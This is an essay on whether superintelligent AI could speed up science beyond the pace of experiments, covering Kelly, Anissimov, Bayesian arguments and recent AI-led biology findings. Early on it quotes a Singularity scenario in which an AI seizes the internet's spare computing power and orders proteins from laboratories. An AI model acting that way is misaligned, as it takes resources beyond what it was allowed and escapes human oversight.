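# Can experiments be sped up beyond human calendar time? What limits the speed of scientific discovery

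## What is the dispute about calendar time?

The dispute is about how far a very capable artificial intelligence could shorten the calendar time that discoveries take. Calendar time is time as it passes in the outside world, however fast the investigator thinks. Scientific discovery requires both reasoning about evidence and gathering more of it, usually by experiment. Computers already do part of the reasoning much faster than people can. Gathering evidence may not speed up as much, because it often depends on a physical process with its own pace, such as the growth of a bacterial culture or a patient's response to a drug.

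Forecasts from AI companies have given the dispute some urgency. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). Amodei also lists factors that would keep this roughly tenfold speed-up from being larger. The FutureTech researchers call themselves "cautiously ambivalent". In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) question predictions of a century of progress in a decade. The dispute is older than these forecasts, and most of the arguments in it already appear in an exchange between two essayists in 2008 and 2013.

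### Kelly's argument

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized the idea of the Singularity in *Thinkism* (2008), published on his blog, The Technium. The Singularity is a predicted moment when machines smarter than people start to improve themselves and quickly solve one technical problem after another. Kelly quotes a scenario from believers in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold in a few hours more. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories that make peptides (short protein chains). Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building better devices. Kelly himself thinks "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

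Kelly thinks the machine might well arrive before 2045, but he argues that the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve our problems. Nobody, he argues, could work out how a cell ages by reading and contemplating every paper in the world, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Someone has to run the experiments, and with living organisms these take years, months or at the very least days, since nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. In physics the limit is equipment, because even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider (the machine that smashes particles together).

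Kelly argues that simulation doesn't remove the limit of calendar time. A computer model of a cell could run many times faster than the cell, but somebody must test the model against real cells, and that testing goes at the pace of the cells. Kelly (2017) later added that the test is needed because a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. A reader of Kelly's Substack republication of *Thinkism* objected that biologists, economists and astrophysicists already work with digital twins, detailed computer models of particular real systems, and that experimenting on such a model is thinking. The same reader granted that a model won't cover everything, so the objection leaves Kelly's point about testing largely unanswered.

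Both Kelly and those he disagrees with expect AI to speed up science. In 2008 he wrote that a super AI could undoubtedly accelerate science and that the rate of discovery would "hopefully" rise significantly; by 2017 he had changed "hopefully" to "certainly". The two sides differ about how large the speedup would be and whether there is a floor, meaning a shortest time for a given discovery that no amount of intelligence could reduce. Kelly doesn't estimate either one. His argument seriously weakens the scenario he quotes, where everything happens within a few days and every step works at the first attempt. It is much weaker, as it stands, against a tenfold speedup over a decade, because a month-long experiment could be run 120 times in a row in ten years.

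### The reply

*Think Twice* (2013) is a long, direct reply to Kelly. The repost in circulation, dated 31 January 2013, has no byline, but the essay appears to be by Michael Anissimov. The Alignment Forum lists him as a former media director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The essay draws two questions from Kelly's argument: how hard it is for a given thinker to reach a given conclusion from given data, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to.

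On data, his evidence is a set of cases where people managed with very little, or failed to use what they had. In one study half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, and yet the first historic flight came only in 1783. Anissimov concludes that breakthroughs may need less data than we suppose, and that a better mind would need less again. The portrait supports this poorly. People who recognised Napoleon had seen his face many times before, so the 168 bits only had to pick out something already in memory, which is a long way from learning a fact that nobody knows. The balloon is a better case, because there the missing ingredient really does seem to have been an idea. (Somebody would still have had to build one and see whether it flew.)

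*Think Twice* names four ways to speed up experimental work: running experiments faster, running them more efficiently, running them in parallel, and choosing the most useful ones to begin with.

Anissimov proposes speeding up experiments by shrinking the apparatus. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, an experimenter could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber. This would be faster, because a body falls through a height *h* in a time √(2*h*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A fall of 56 metres takes about 3.4 seconds, and a fall of 56 micrometres takes a thousandth of that. His proposal for cells is less convincing. He suggests building chemical networks that imitate cellular processes but run faster than the cell. Such a network is still a simulation, made of chemicals instead of code, and someone would have to check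 it against real cells, so Kelly's objection still applies.

Anissimov uses "efficiency" to mean getting the same information from less material. With better sensors, ten cells may provide as much information as a million. His example of parallel work is a real screening robot that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. On the choice of experiments, he says that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. He gives no case in which anyone achieved that ratio, so it is best taken as an illustration.

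The essay is least convincing on speed of thought. Anissimov imagines a mind running at ten million times human speed and suggests that its calendar might be marked in microseconds instead of months. That would be true of its thinking, but a culture that needs sixteen hours to grow would still need sixteen hours, which would feel to that mind like some 18,000 years. If only thought gets faster, experiments account for a larger share of the delay.

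Towards the end he concedes that physical experiments will still be necessary to verify models, but argues that once part of a model has passed its test, the AI can rely on that part at simulation speed. This brings the two writers closer than their tone suggests. Both think a model has to be tested against the real world at some point, but they disagree about how often it has to be retested.

### One turn of the research cycle

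A small example helps to show where the time goes. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a certain compound slows the growth of bacteria. (The durations below are invented round numbers.)

The experiment starts with the idea that the compound resembles a known antibiotic. The chemist designs the test by picking a strain, a concentration and a temperature, and planning an untreated culture for comparison. To assemble the apparatus, she orders the compound, prepares the growth medium, raises a starter culture and calibrates an instrument that measures how cloudy each culture is, since more bacteria make the liquid cloudier. She runs the experiment by mixing everything and letting the cultures grow, then analyzes the results by comparing the two growth curves. The last step is vetting, in which people or systems other than those that produced the result check it. Another laboratory might repeat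 the test and make sure that the compound doesn't itself change how cloudy the liquid looks.

Better thinking can shorten the time spent on an experiment's idea, design and analysis almost without limit, but it does less to shorten the run itself. Suppose untreated bacteria double every 20 minutes and treated ones every 22. If the two cultures start equal, the untreated one is larger by a factor of 2^(*t*/220) after *t* minutes, so it is twice as large after 220 minutes. An instrument that can reliably detect a 10 per cent difference would show the gap after about half an hour. Better thinking can't eliminate this wait, but its length depends on the instrument as well as the bacteria.

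Latency is the time from starting one experiment to having its result. If the chemist starts her cultures in the afternoon and reads them the next morning, the latency is most of a day (rounded here to one day), even though the difference was measurable within an hour.

Throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time. A standard plastic plate has 96 small wells, each of which can hold its own culture. If the chemist puts a different compound in every well (ignoring the wells she would need for comparison), she completes 96 experiments a day instead of one, but her latency stays the same.

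Serial depth is the number of experiments that must follow one another because each depends on the result of the last. Suppose she finds one promising compound on the plate. She then tests it at a range of concentrations, which she couldn't sensibly have chosen before. Next she tries chemical variants of the molecule at the concentration that worked, and finally she checks whether bacteria become resistant to the best variant. With a latency of one day, these four rounds take four days, however many plates she owns.

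A rough lower limit on the time the experimental part of a project takes is its serial depth multiplied by the latency, or the number of experiments divided by the throughput, whichever is longer. Suppose each of the four rounds fills three plates, or 1,152 tests in all. A laboratory that handles one plate a day needs twelve days, while one that handles either three or thirty plates a day needs four.

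By this arithmetic, Anissimov's methods have different effects. Running an experiment faster cuts latency. Running experiments in parallel raises throughput, and so does using less material when materials are scarce. The screening robot is therefore strong evidence that throughput can be raised, but it isn't evidence that the latency set by a cell's slow metabolism can be cut. Choosing experiments better can reduce how many are needed, but whether that saves calendar time depends on how they were arranged. Cutting the thousand experiments to ten saves 99 per cent of the time if each had to wait for the one before, but it saves money and no time if all of them would have run in one parallel batch. The scenario Kelly quotes has a serial depth of one, because it involves a single order and a single delivery, and the device works the first time.

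### Three claims in one phrase

"Experiments take calendar time" can mean at least three different things, and people on both sides slide between them.

One possible claim about calendar time is that a single experiment has a minimum duration. Kelly's remark about metabolism is an example. Researchers can test such a claim by trying to shorten a particular experiment while still answering the same question, for example with a more sensitive detector, a smaller apparatus or a faster-growing organism. If these attempts keep succeeding, the minimum was lower than it seemed. Some questions include a fixed duration, though. A trial can't measure five-year survival in two years, and at most researchers can find an earlier measurement that predicts it.

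It can also mean that many experiments must run in sequence. Kelly's 2008 essay only touches on this claim, in a remark that immortality would take many generations of experiments. He makes it more fully in 2017, when he says that experiments yield contradictory data, which then require further experiments. The useful evidence on this claim is historical. One can list the experiments behind a discovery and ask which of them nobody could have designed without an earlier result. One can also look for laboratories that ran a large batch at once and reached in two rounds what others had reached in ten. Anissimov's ten-against-a-thousand comparison, if it is relevant at all, bears on this claim, but it is only a guess without cases of this sort.

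Or it can mean that people and institutions are slow. Compounds are held up in the post, applications wait for committees, and a plate stays in the incubator until somebody comes in to read it. Records of how much time in real projects goes to work and how much to waiting would test this, as would episodes in which the same kind of research suddenly went faster. *Think Twice* offers the Second World War as one such episode, crediting its six years with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear power and weapons, and general-purpose computers. Anissimov puts the rate of innovation at three to four times that of a similar period before the war, but admits that the exact factor is subjective. The list somewhat overstates the war's effect, since working radar dates from the mid-1930s and a German jet flew in August 1939, days before the fighting began. Still, money, staff and urgency plainly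 shortened the time from prototype to use without changing the pace of any natural process.

Kelly's argument needs a lower limit on how long experiments take, and only a minimum duration or a necessary sequence of steps sets one. Slow institutions may delay discoveries for decades in practice, but an AI with enough resources and permission could in principle go around them, so showing that they cause most of the delay would support Anissimov. Kelly's collider is an awkward example because it involves both kinds of delay. Each collision takes a tiny fraction of a second, but it takes years to design, fund and build the machine and then record enough collisions to be sure of a rare one. Some of that time goes to tunnelling and cooling magnets and some to governments agreeing on a budget, and the total construction time doesn't show how much goes to each.

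## How much can be learned by thinking harder about data that already exist?

If the measurements that answer a question already exist, a fast enough thinker might find the answer in hours without running a new experiment, so neither latency nor serial depth would matter. Kelly doubts that existing papers hold enough of the right data for this, while Anissimov thinks a better mind would need far less data. Probability theory helps determine how much of each view is true.

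### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing one's confidence in a theory when new data come in. For two competing theories it takes a short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times as probable one theory is as the other before the data are considered, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the data are under one theory as under the other.

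The chemist from the previous section starts with odds of 1 to 9 that her compound slows bacterial growth, because most compounds do nothing to bacteria (the numbers are again invented). Her instrument then shows slow growth, which it would do in 80 per cent of tests if the compound works and in 10 per cent if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8, and her odds become 8 to 9, or nearly even. A second, independent test with the same result multiplies the odds by 8 again, making them 64 to 9, or about 7 to 1.

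Now a colleague suggests that the compound doesn't affect the bacteria and just makes the liquid look clearer. Both theories predict the readings she has, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the readings don't change the odds. She can't learn which theory is right by thinking longer about those readings or by taking more with the same instrument. She needs a measurement for which the theories predict different results, such as a count of living cells.

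Scientists can't change a likelihood ratio by thinking, but they can work out what a theory predicts. This is sometimes so difficult that nobody realises old data already separate two theories. They can also come up with new theories, which matters because Bayes' theorem only compares theories that somebody has already thought of.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time. It replaced Newton's theory, in which masses pull on each other across empty space. Yudkowsky allowed that the superintelligence might still favour Newton's theory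 at that point, but he thought it would be actively considering Einstein's.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that the passage is wrong, or at least misleading. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, which seems to be evidence against a force between masses. The force exists, but its effect is far too small to see. For two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart, Newton's formula gives a pull of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which accelerates each apple at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times smaller, apparently from forgetting to divide by the mass.) In ten seconds each apple would move little more than a nanometre, and a gentle breeze would push on it several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity does.

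The frames also don't show why the apple falls. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything through some hidden property like electric charge. These theories predict the same pictures as Newton's, so the likelihood ratios between them are 1. titotal presents two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

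Telling general relativity from Newton's theory would be harder still. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories differ by a fraction of roughly *gR*/*c*², where *g* is as before, *R* is the Earth's radius and *c* is the speed of light. This comes to 9.8 × (6.4 × 10⁶) / (3 × 10⁸)², or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than one part in a billion. At 30 frames a second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple dropped from rest falls 2.2 centimetres. The correction shifts it by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom. If the picture covers a metre of the scene with a thousand rows of pixels, each pixel covers a millimetre, more than 60 million times the shift.

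Good software can locate an object to a fraction of a pixel, so suppose the machine measures the apple's position with a random error σ of a tenth of a millimetre. If the two predictions differ by δ, each measurement adds on average δ²/2σ² to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which here is about 10⁻¹⁴. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 would take some 270 trillion frames, or nearly 300,000 years of video. Even this is an underestimate, because the shift looks just like a very slightly different value of *g*, and the machine isn't given *g* in advance. With only three frames, it couldn't check that the acceleration is constant, since some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly.

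But Yudkowsky didn't claim that the frames would single out general relativity. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that no real computer could carry out in full. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each additional bit of program length. General relativity takes few symbols to write down, so it has some weight before the apple falls. The frames then rule out vast numbers of worlds, such as those without solid objects or without motion, which raises general relativity's share of the remaining weight. But its odds against Newton's theory don't change. If its program is 100 bits longer than Newton's, those odds are 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ both before and after the apple falls.

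Distinguishing between proposing a theory and confirming it resolves much of the disagreement. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would give general relativity a fairly high probability, and the arithmetic rules that out. Yudkowsky may well be right if he means only that the machine would have the theory on its list of candidates, but that isn't much use if the list is astronomically long. A summary reproduced in the LessWrong post *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes only the more modest claim that one or two frames of a picture could lead to something like Galileo's law of falling bodies.

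Yudkowsky concedes that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it, and the plot of his story depends on this. Aliens send the Earth a grid of about four million bits by making stars flicker. After years of work, brilliant physicists are left with two rival theories of the grid. Ten years after the first grid, a second one begins to arrive, and its first 128 bits are enough to rule out one of the theories. At the story's rate of one bit a second, those bits take about two minutes to arrive.

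### Einstein, Mercury and the eclipses

Einstein had much more to work with than an apple. By 1907 he had his own special theory of relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light, and Newton's gravity conflicted with this by acting instantly. He also knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, so a person in a closed box can't tell whether the box is resting on a planet or accelerating through space. Einstein could use this as a clue, whereas in titotal's spaceship example the same ambiguity just leaves a machine with a webcam one more theory it can't rule out.

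Einstein also had an unexplained measurement. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, slowly moves around the sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that those pulls left 38 arcseconds per century of this motion unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Simon Newcomb revised the figure to 43 in 1882. A draft theory that Einstein worked on in 1913 gave only 18. His final theory of November 1915 gave 43, and it had no adjustable number he could have tuned to fit.

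This was strong evidence, although the data were decades old. Suppose a rival explanation, such as an undiscovered planet, was equally likely to produce any figure from 0 to 100 arcseconds. Its chance of producing one within half an arcsecond of 43 would be about one in a hundred. General relativity was almost certain to produce a figure in that range, so the likelihood ratio is close to 100. The date of the measurement isn't part of this calculation, and it matters only if the theorist adjusted the theory to fit the data.

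The other famous test measures how much starlight bends as it passes the sun. In 1911 Einstein predicted a deflection of 0.83 arcseconds for light grazing the sun's edge. He had allowed for the effect of gravity on time but not yet for the curvature of space, which doubles the answer. In 1915 he corrected the prediction to about 1.7 arcseconds. Astronomers could check this only during a total eclipse, when the moon blocks the glare and stars near the sun become visible. Rain prevented an Argentine expedition to Brazil from making observations in 1912. In August 1914 a German team under Erwin Freundlich was in Crimea when the First World War broke out, and the Russians interned its members before the eclipse. An American team near Kiev could not observe the same eclipse because of clouds.

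The failures were lucky for Einstein, because a good photograph in 1914 would have shown about twice the bending he was then predicting. Two British teams succeeded on 29 May 1919. The best telescope at Sobral, in Brazil, gave 1.98 arcseconds, and Arthur Eddington's plates from the island of Príncipe gave 1.61. Given its stated error, the Príncipe figure alone favours the full deflection over the half by only about 4 to 1, so most of the evidence comes from Sobral. A second telescope there gave 0.93, close to the half value, but the astronomers discounted it because the sun's heat had apparently spoiled its focus.

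The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* uses this history to argue that good thinkers needn't wait for tests. It gives the time before general relativity was tested against new data as eight years, but for the theory of 1915 it was three and a half. Eight years is the gap between the 1911 prediction and the 1919 eclipse, which was evidence against that prediction.

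The argument partly survives the correction, because Mercury's orbit was good evidence for the theory before anyone photographed an eclipse to test it. But Einstein counted Mercury as a success at once and presented it to the Prussian Academy in November 1915, so the site overstates its case when it adds that scientists didn't count it because the data were old. The history also shows why new data were worth having. In 1911 Einstein was thinking about the bending of light as well as anyone, and he still predicted only half the correct amount.

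### Thought as a substitute for tests

The site argues more broadly that thinking can substitute for experiments. It accepts that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, since they would still have to wait for some results, but it lists six ways to wait less. Only one of them is learning from existing data, by realising that earlier observations already contain the answer.

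Four of the others are better ways of experimenting. A thinker might find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. It might combine several tests in one and untangle the results afterwards, which takes more thought but fewer rounds. It might also build better equipment, and the site's example is to order one bacterium that carries the genes for a whole set of drugs instead of ordering each drug separately. Like Anissimov's methods, all four still require laboratory work.

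The remaining suggestion is to skip the test and build a device that works whichever of the ten best guesses is true. The site gives the example of GPS satellites, which it says had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The 1977 test satellite instead had a clock correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They ran the clock without the correction for about 20 days and found that it gained on clocks on Earth by nearly the predicted amount, about 38 microseconds a day. So the engineers hedged, but they also ran an experiment. Hedging also works only if one of the guesses is true and the device can accommodate all of them. It wouldn't work for ten rival drugs, for example, because a patient can't safely take them all at once.

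If Anyone Builds It doesn't estimate how often any of the six methods works. The list is a good reason to doubt that a better thinker would need as many experiments as people now run, but it doesn't show what fraction of them would be enough.

### Testing AI on old knowledge

Researchers could try to measure how far an AI gets on existing data by giving it only what scientists knew before a discovery. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as a measure of whether AI can produce transformative science. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has popularised a similar idea. According to Mentat, a website that covers AI, he would train a model on the world's knowledge up to 1905, give it the puzzling experiments of the time and see whether it could invent special relativity. He said current systems "clearly can't".

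Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, suggests a reason in *LLMs can't jump*. He argues that language models are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at formal proof, but have no mechanism for abduction, the step of inventing a new explanation. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had so few observations to find a pattern in. If Zahavy is right, AI is weak at the step that takes no calendar time. However, this is a position paper from January 2026, and a claim about what models can't do is hard to test.

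Any large modern model has read about relativity thousands of times, so rederiving it would prove little. To avoid this contamination, an independent researcher, Michael Hla, trained a model on roughly 22 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from before 1900 and filtered out references to later physics, according to the website AI Productivity. He then trained it further on about 2,600 physics texts by physicists such as Newton, Faraday and Maxwell. When he showed it the experimental results that had led to modern physics, its answers occasionally touched on the right idea, according to Mentat, but it also explained particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers".

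Neither the model's successes nor its failures are strong evidence. It has only 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards, so its failures are weak evidence of what a large model could do with the same texts. Its successes are hard to judge because someone who knew the answer chose which experiments to show it, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many oddities mattered.

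A larger attempt uses texts that are too recent to test whether an AI could infer relativity on its own. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* describes Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters that Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine trained only on English texts from before 1931. By then relativity had been in print for about 25 years, and the 1919 eclipse test of it had been front-page news. Researchers can still use the model to test how well an AI anticipates later developments, such as computer programming, although modern material that slips into the old texts remains a problem. The British research agency ARIA proposes instead, in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), to test whether AI systems can infer new rules rather than simple derivations of what they have read.

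### Connections that nobody had made

Most discoveries are much smaller than relativity, and thinking harder about existing data has a better record of producing these. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed two sets of medical papers that didn't refer to each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and platelets less sticky. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have thick blood and sticky platelets. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help them. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped patients with the primary form, but not those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

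Don Swanson's method, now called literature-based discovery, looks for a link from A to B in one set of papers and from B to C in another, then proposes a link from A to C. Computers do this easily, but they propose far too many links. If fish oil affects 100 things in the body and each matters in 100 diseases, there are up to 10,000 proposals. Better reasoning can rank them, but the papers rarely show which are true, because nobody has measured the effect of A on C.

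Databases of raw measurements offer more than published conclusions do. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. DNA databases are even larger, and no person has read most of what they contain. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had found a new enzyme system in DNA data "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

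Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems down to 20. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the main find, which they call ART, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. One copy of Claude noticed a long row of repeated DNA and a partner gene beside the gene for one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, now used for gene editing, as a similar row of repeats.

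A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described such an enzyme and the stretch of DNA next to it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. The paper missed the repeats and their connection with the partner gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had studied the same system for four years. He had found the enzymes in 2022 and the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026)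 reports that he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and that he told a reporter Claude could also access his project files and work messages. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

The resemblance between the two findings is weak evidence about who is right, because it would be expected both if Mestre's work had somehow reached the model and if two groups had searched the same public data for the same kind of oddity. Yoon and colleagues say that the session transcripts show Claude spotting the repeats by reading the DNA directly. This is some evidence for an independent find, but a model given a hint about where to look might have produced a similar transcript. Mestre told CNN that he can't show that Anthropic took his work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s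 ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

How much calendar time Claude saved depends largely on which account is true. If Claude had no help, 21 hours of reading replaced weeks or months of expert work. If it had absorbed Mestre's results, the 21 hours partly measure how fast it can find something a person had already found. Either way, the pattern was in public data and almost everyone had overlooked it. Anthropic's biologists have shown in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, but they still don't know what the system does. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work lies in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge".

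A later Anthropic project gives some idea of how often laboratory tests confirm such patterns. It concerned vaults, hollow particles that occur by the thousand in animal cells. Biologists discovered vaults in 1986 and still don't know what they are for, and mice without the main vault gene have no obvious health problems. The Russian news report *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) describes how Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and found possible relatives of the main vault protein in bacteria, in other single-celled organisms called archaea, and in viruses. The researchers put 44 of the genes into the bacterium *E. coli*. They could purify protein from 15 of them, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like structures. Some of the other genes may fail only in *E. coli*. The biochemist Edward Marcotte said that the candidates fitted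 earlier studies and that the laboratory proof of assembly was the more substantial result. Mestre has raised a similar complaint about this project, and Anthropic again denies any influence.

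## When is observation enough, and when must one intervene?

Existing data come mostly from observation, which means recording what happens without changing it. An intervention sets some factor to see what changes, and it usually takes more calendar time than looking something up. In *Think Twice*, Anissimov says the subject determines whether observation is enough. We can see that living things consist of cells, and we can see the Moon's surface, but he thinks that finding out how metabolism works, or what lies under the Moon's surface, "requires experimentation, trial and error".

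### Looking inside the Moon

The Moon is a poor example for his rule, because observation has revealed a lot about its interior. In 2012 NASA's GRAIL mission flew two probes around the Moon in formation. Stronger gravity ahead pulled on the leading probe slightly before the other, which changed the distance between them. The probes measured that distance by radio, and scientists turned the changes into a gravity map. JPL's *NASA's GRAIL Creates Most Accurate Moon Gravity Map* (2012) puts the average thickness of the crust at 34 to 43 kilometres, which is 10 to 20 kilometres thinner than scientists had thought. Gravity data alone can't determine the thickness, so NASA maps it by assuming that the crust has the same density everywhere.

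The same probes also measured how the Moon's gravity changes slightly each month as the Earth's pull flexes it. Park, Berne and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal asymmetry in the Moon's mantle inferred from monthly tidal response*, found that one measure of this change was about 72 per cent larger than it would be if the Moon's interior were the same on all sides. They think the mantle is 100 to 200 degrees warmer on the near side than on the far side. GRAIL's scientists had already seen high values in the full data, but they didn't report them because they had assumed a symmetrical Moon and thought the values unrealistic. This supports Anissimov's claim that people often fail to use the data they have.

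But Park and colleagues also relied on a model of the interior built from seismic waves, and the Apollo missions had produced some of those waves on purpose. A seismometer records when waves arrive, but not where or when they started, so a single instrument can't easily tell a distant moonquake with fast waves from a nearby one with slow waves. In April 1970, NASA crashed the empty third stage of Apollo 13's rocket into the Moon, 135 kilometres from the only working seismometer, with the energy of about 11 tonnes of TNT. LROC's *Rocket impacts recorded by the Apollo seismic network* explains that scientists could measure wave speeds directly from such crashes because they knew the time and place of each one. Ewing, Latham and colleagues (1971), in *Seismology of the Moon and Implications on Internal Structure, Origin and Evolution*, call that crash and an earlier one "necessary keys", even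 though they already had about 250 natural signals.

The crashes were necessary only because the Moon had so few seismic stations. On Earth, seismologists worked out most of the interior from natural earthquakes, by comparing arrival times at many stations. Ewing and colleagues estimate that matching the Earth's density of stations would take about 30 on the Moon's near side alone.

The crashes also meant that researchers did not have to wait for natural moonquakes. One group of these occurred only within three days of the Moon's closest approach to the Earth, which comes about every 27.5 days, and most were weak. According to *Empirical Recurrence Rates for Seismic Signals on Planetary Surfaces* (2017), three of the four largest events the Apollo seismometer recorded were rocket stages hitting the Moon. In *Shallow lunar fractures dominate the long-lasting seismic coda*, Zhang, Huang and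 colleagues (2026) still test their model of the crust on 13 recordings of the artificial impacts, because the sources are well known.

### Seeing and doing

GRAIL and the Apollo crashes were both ways of finding out what is there. Observation has a more serious weakness when the question is about causes, such as how metabolism works. Suppose people with a lot of some molecule in their blood tend to have a certain disease. The molecule may cause the disease, the disease may raise the level of the molecule, or a third factor, such as diet, may cause both. All three theories can predict exactly the same correlation. If they do, the likelihood ratios between them are 1, and data from another million patients wouldn't help distinguish them.

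Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, uses notation to distinguish seeing from doing. *P*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of *Y* when we see that *X* has happened, and *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) is its probability when we make *X* happen. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013; first presented in 1995) uses a garden sprinkler as an example. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season, because the season no longer determines whether it runs.

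The two probabilities can even lead to opposite conclusions about whether a treatment helps. In another invented example, half of all patients with an illness have a severe case, and doctors give a drug to 80 per cent of the severe cases but only 20 per cent of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50 per cent recover with the drug and 40 per cent without it. Among mild cases, 90 per cent recover with it and 80 per cent without. The drug helps both groups, but overall only 58 per cent of treated patients recover, against 72 per cent of the untreated, because most of the treated patients had severe cases.

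Severity here is a confounder, a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the doctors recorded it, nobody needs an experiment. An analyst can compare patients within each level of severity, *z*, and then weight the levels by how common they are among all patients:

*P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *z*) *P*(*z*)

This gives a recovery rate of 70 per cent if everyone takes the drug and 60 per cent if nobody does, the same rates a trial would have found.

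The calculation fails if an important confounder is missing from the records. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out that the observed relationship can then differ by any amount from the effect of intervening, and that only assumptions about what causes what can connect the two. Several methods rely on assumptions that are easier to defend. One is the front-door criterion, which *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) extends. It applies when a cause works entirely through an intermediate step that researchers can measure and that the hidden confounder doesn't directly affect.

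In a natural experiment, something unrelated to the outcome determines who gets the treatment. In 1854 two companies supplied water to the same streets of south London, and only one had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage. The physician John Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of the company that hadn't moved its intake, and 37 among customers of the other. Neighbours differed in little except their water supplier, so observing them gave Snow something close to a randomised trial.

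Genes can play a similar role, because chance determines which of a parent's two copies a child inherits. A genetic variant is a good instrument if it changes the suspected cause, has no link to the confounders and affects the disease only through that cause. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so researchers long hoped that raising it would protect the heart. But in a large 2012 genetic study, people with a variant that raises HDL had about the same risk of a heart attack as everyone else. If HDL were protective, they should have had about 13 per cent fewer heart attacks.

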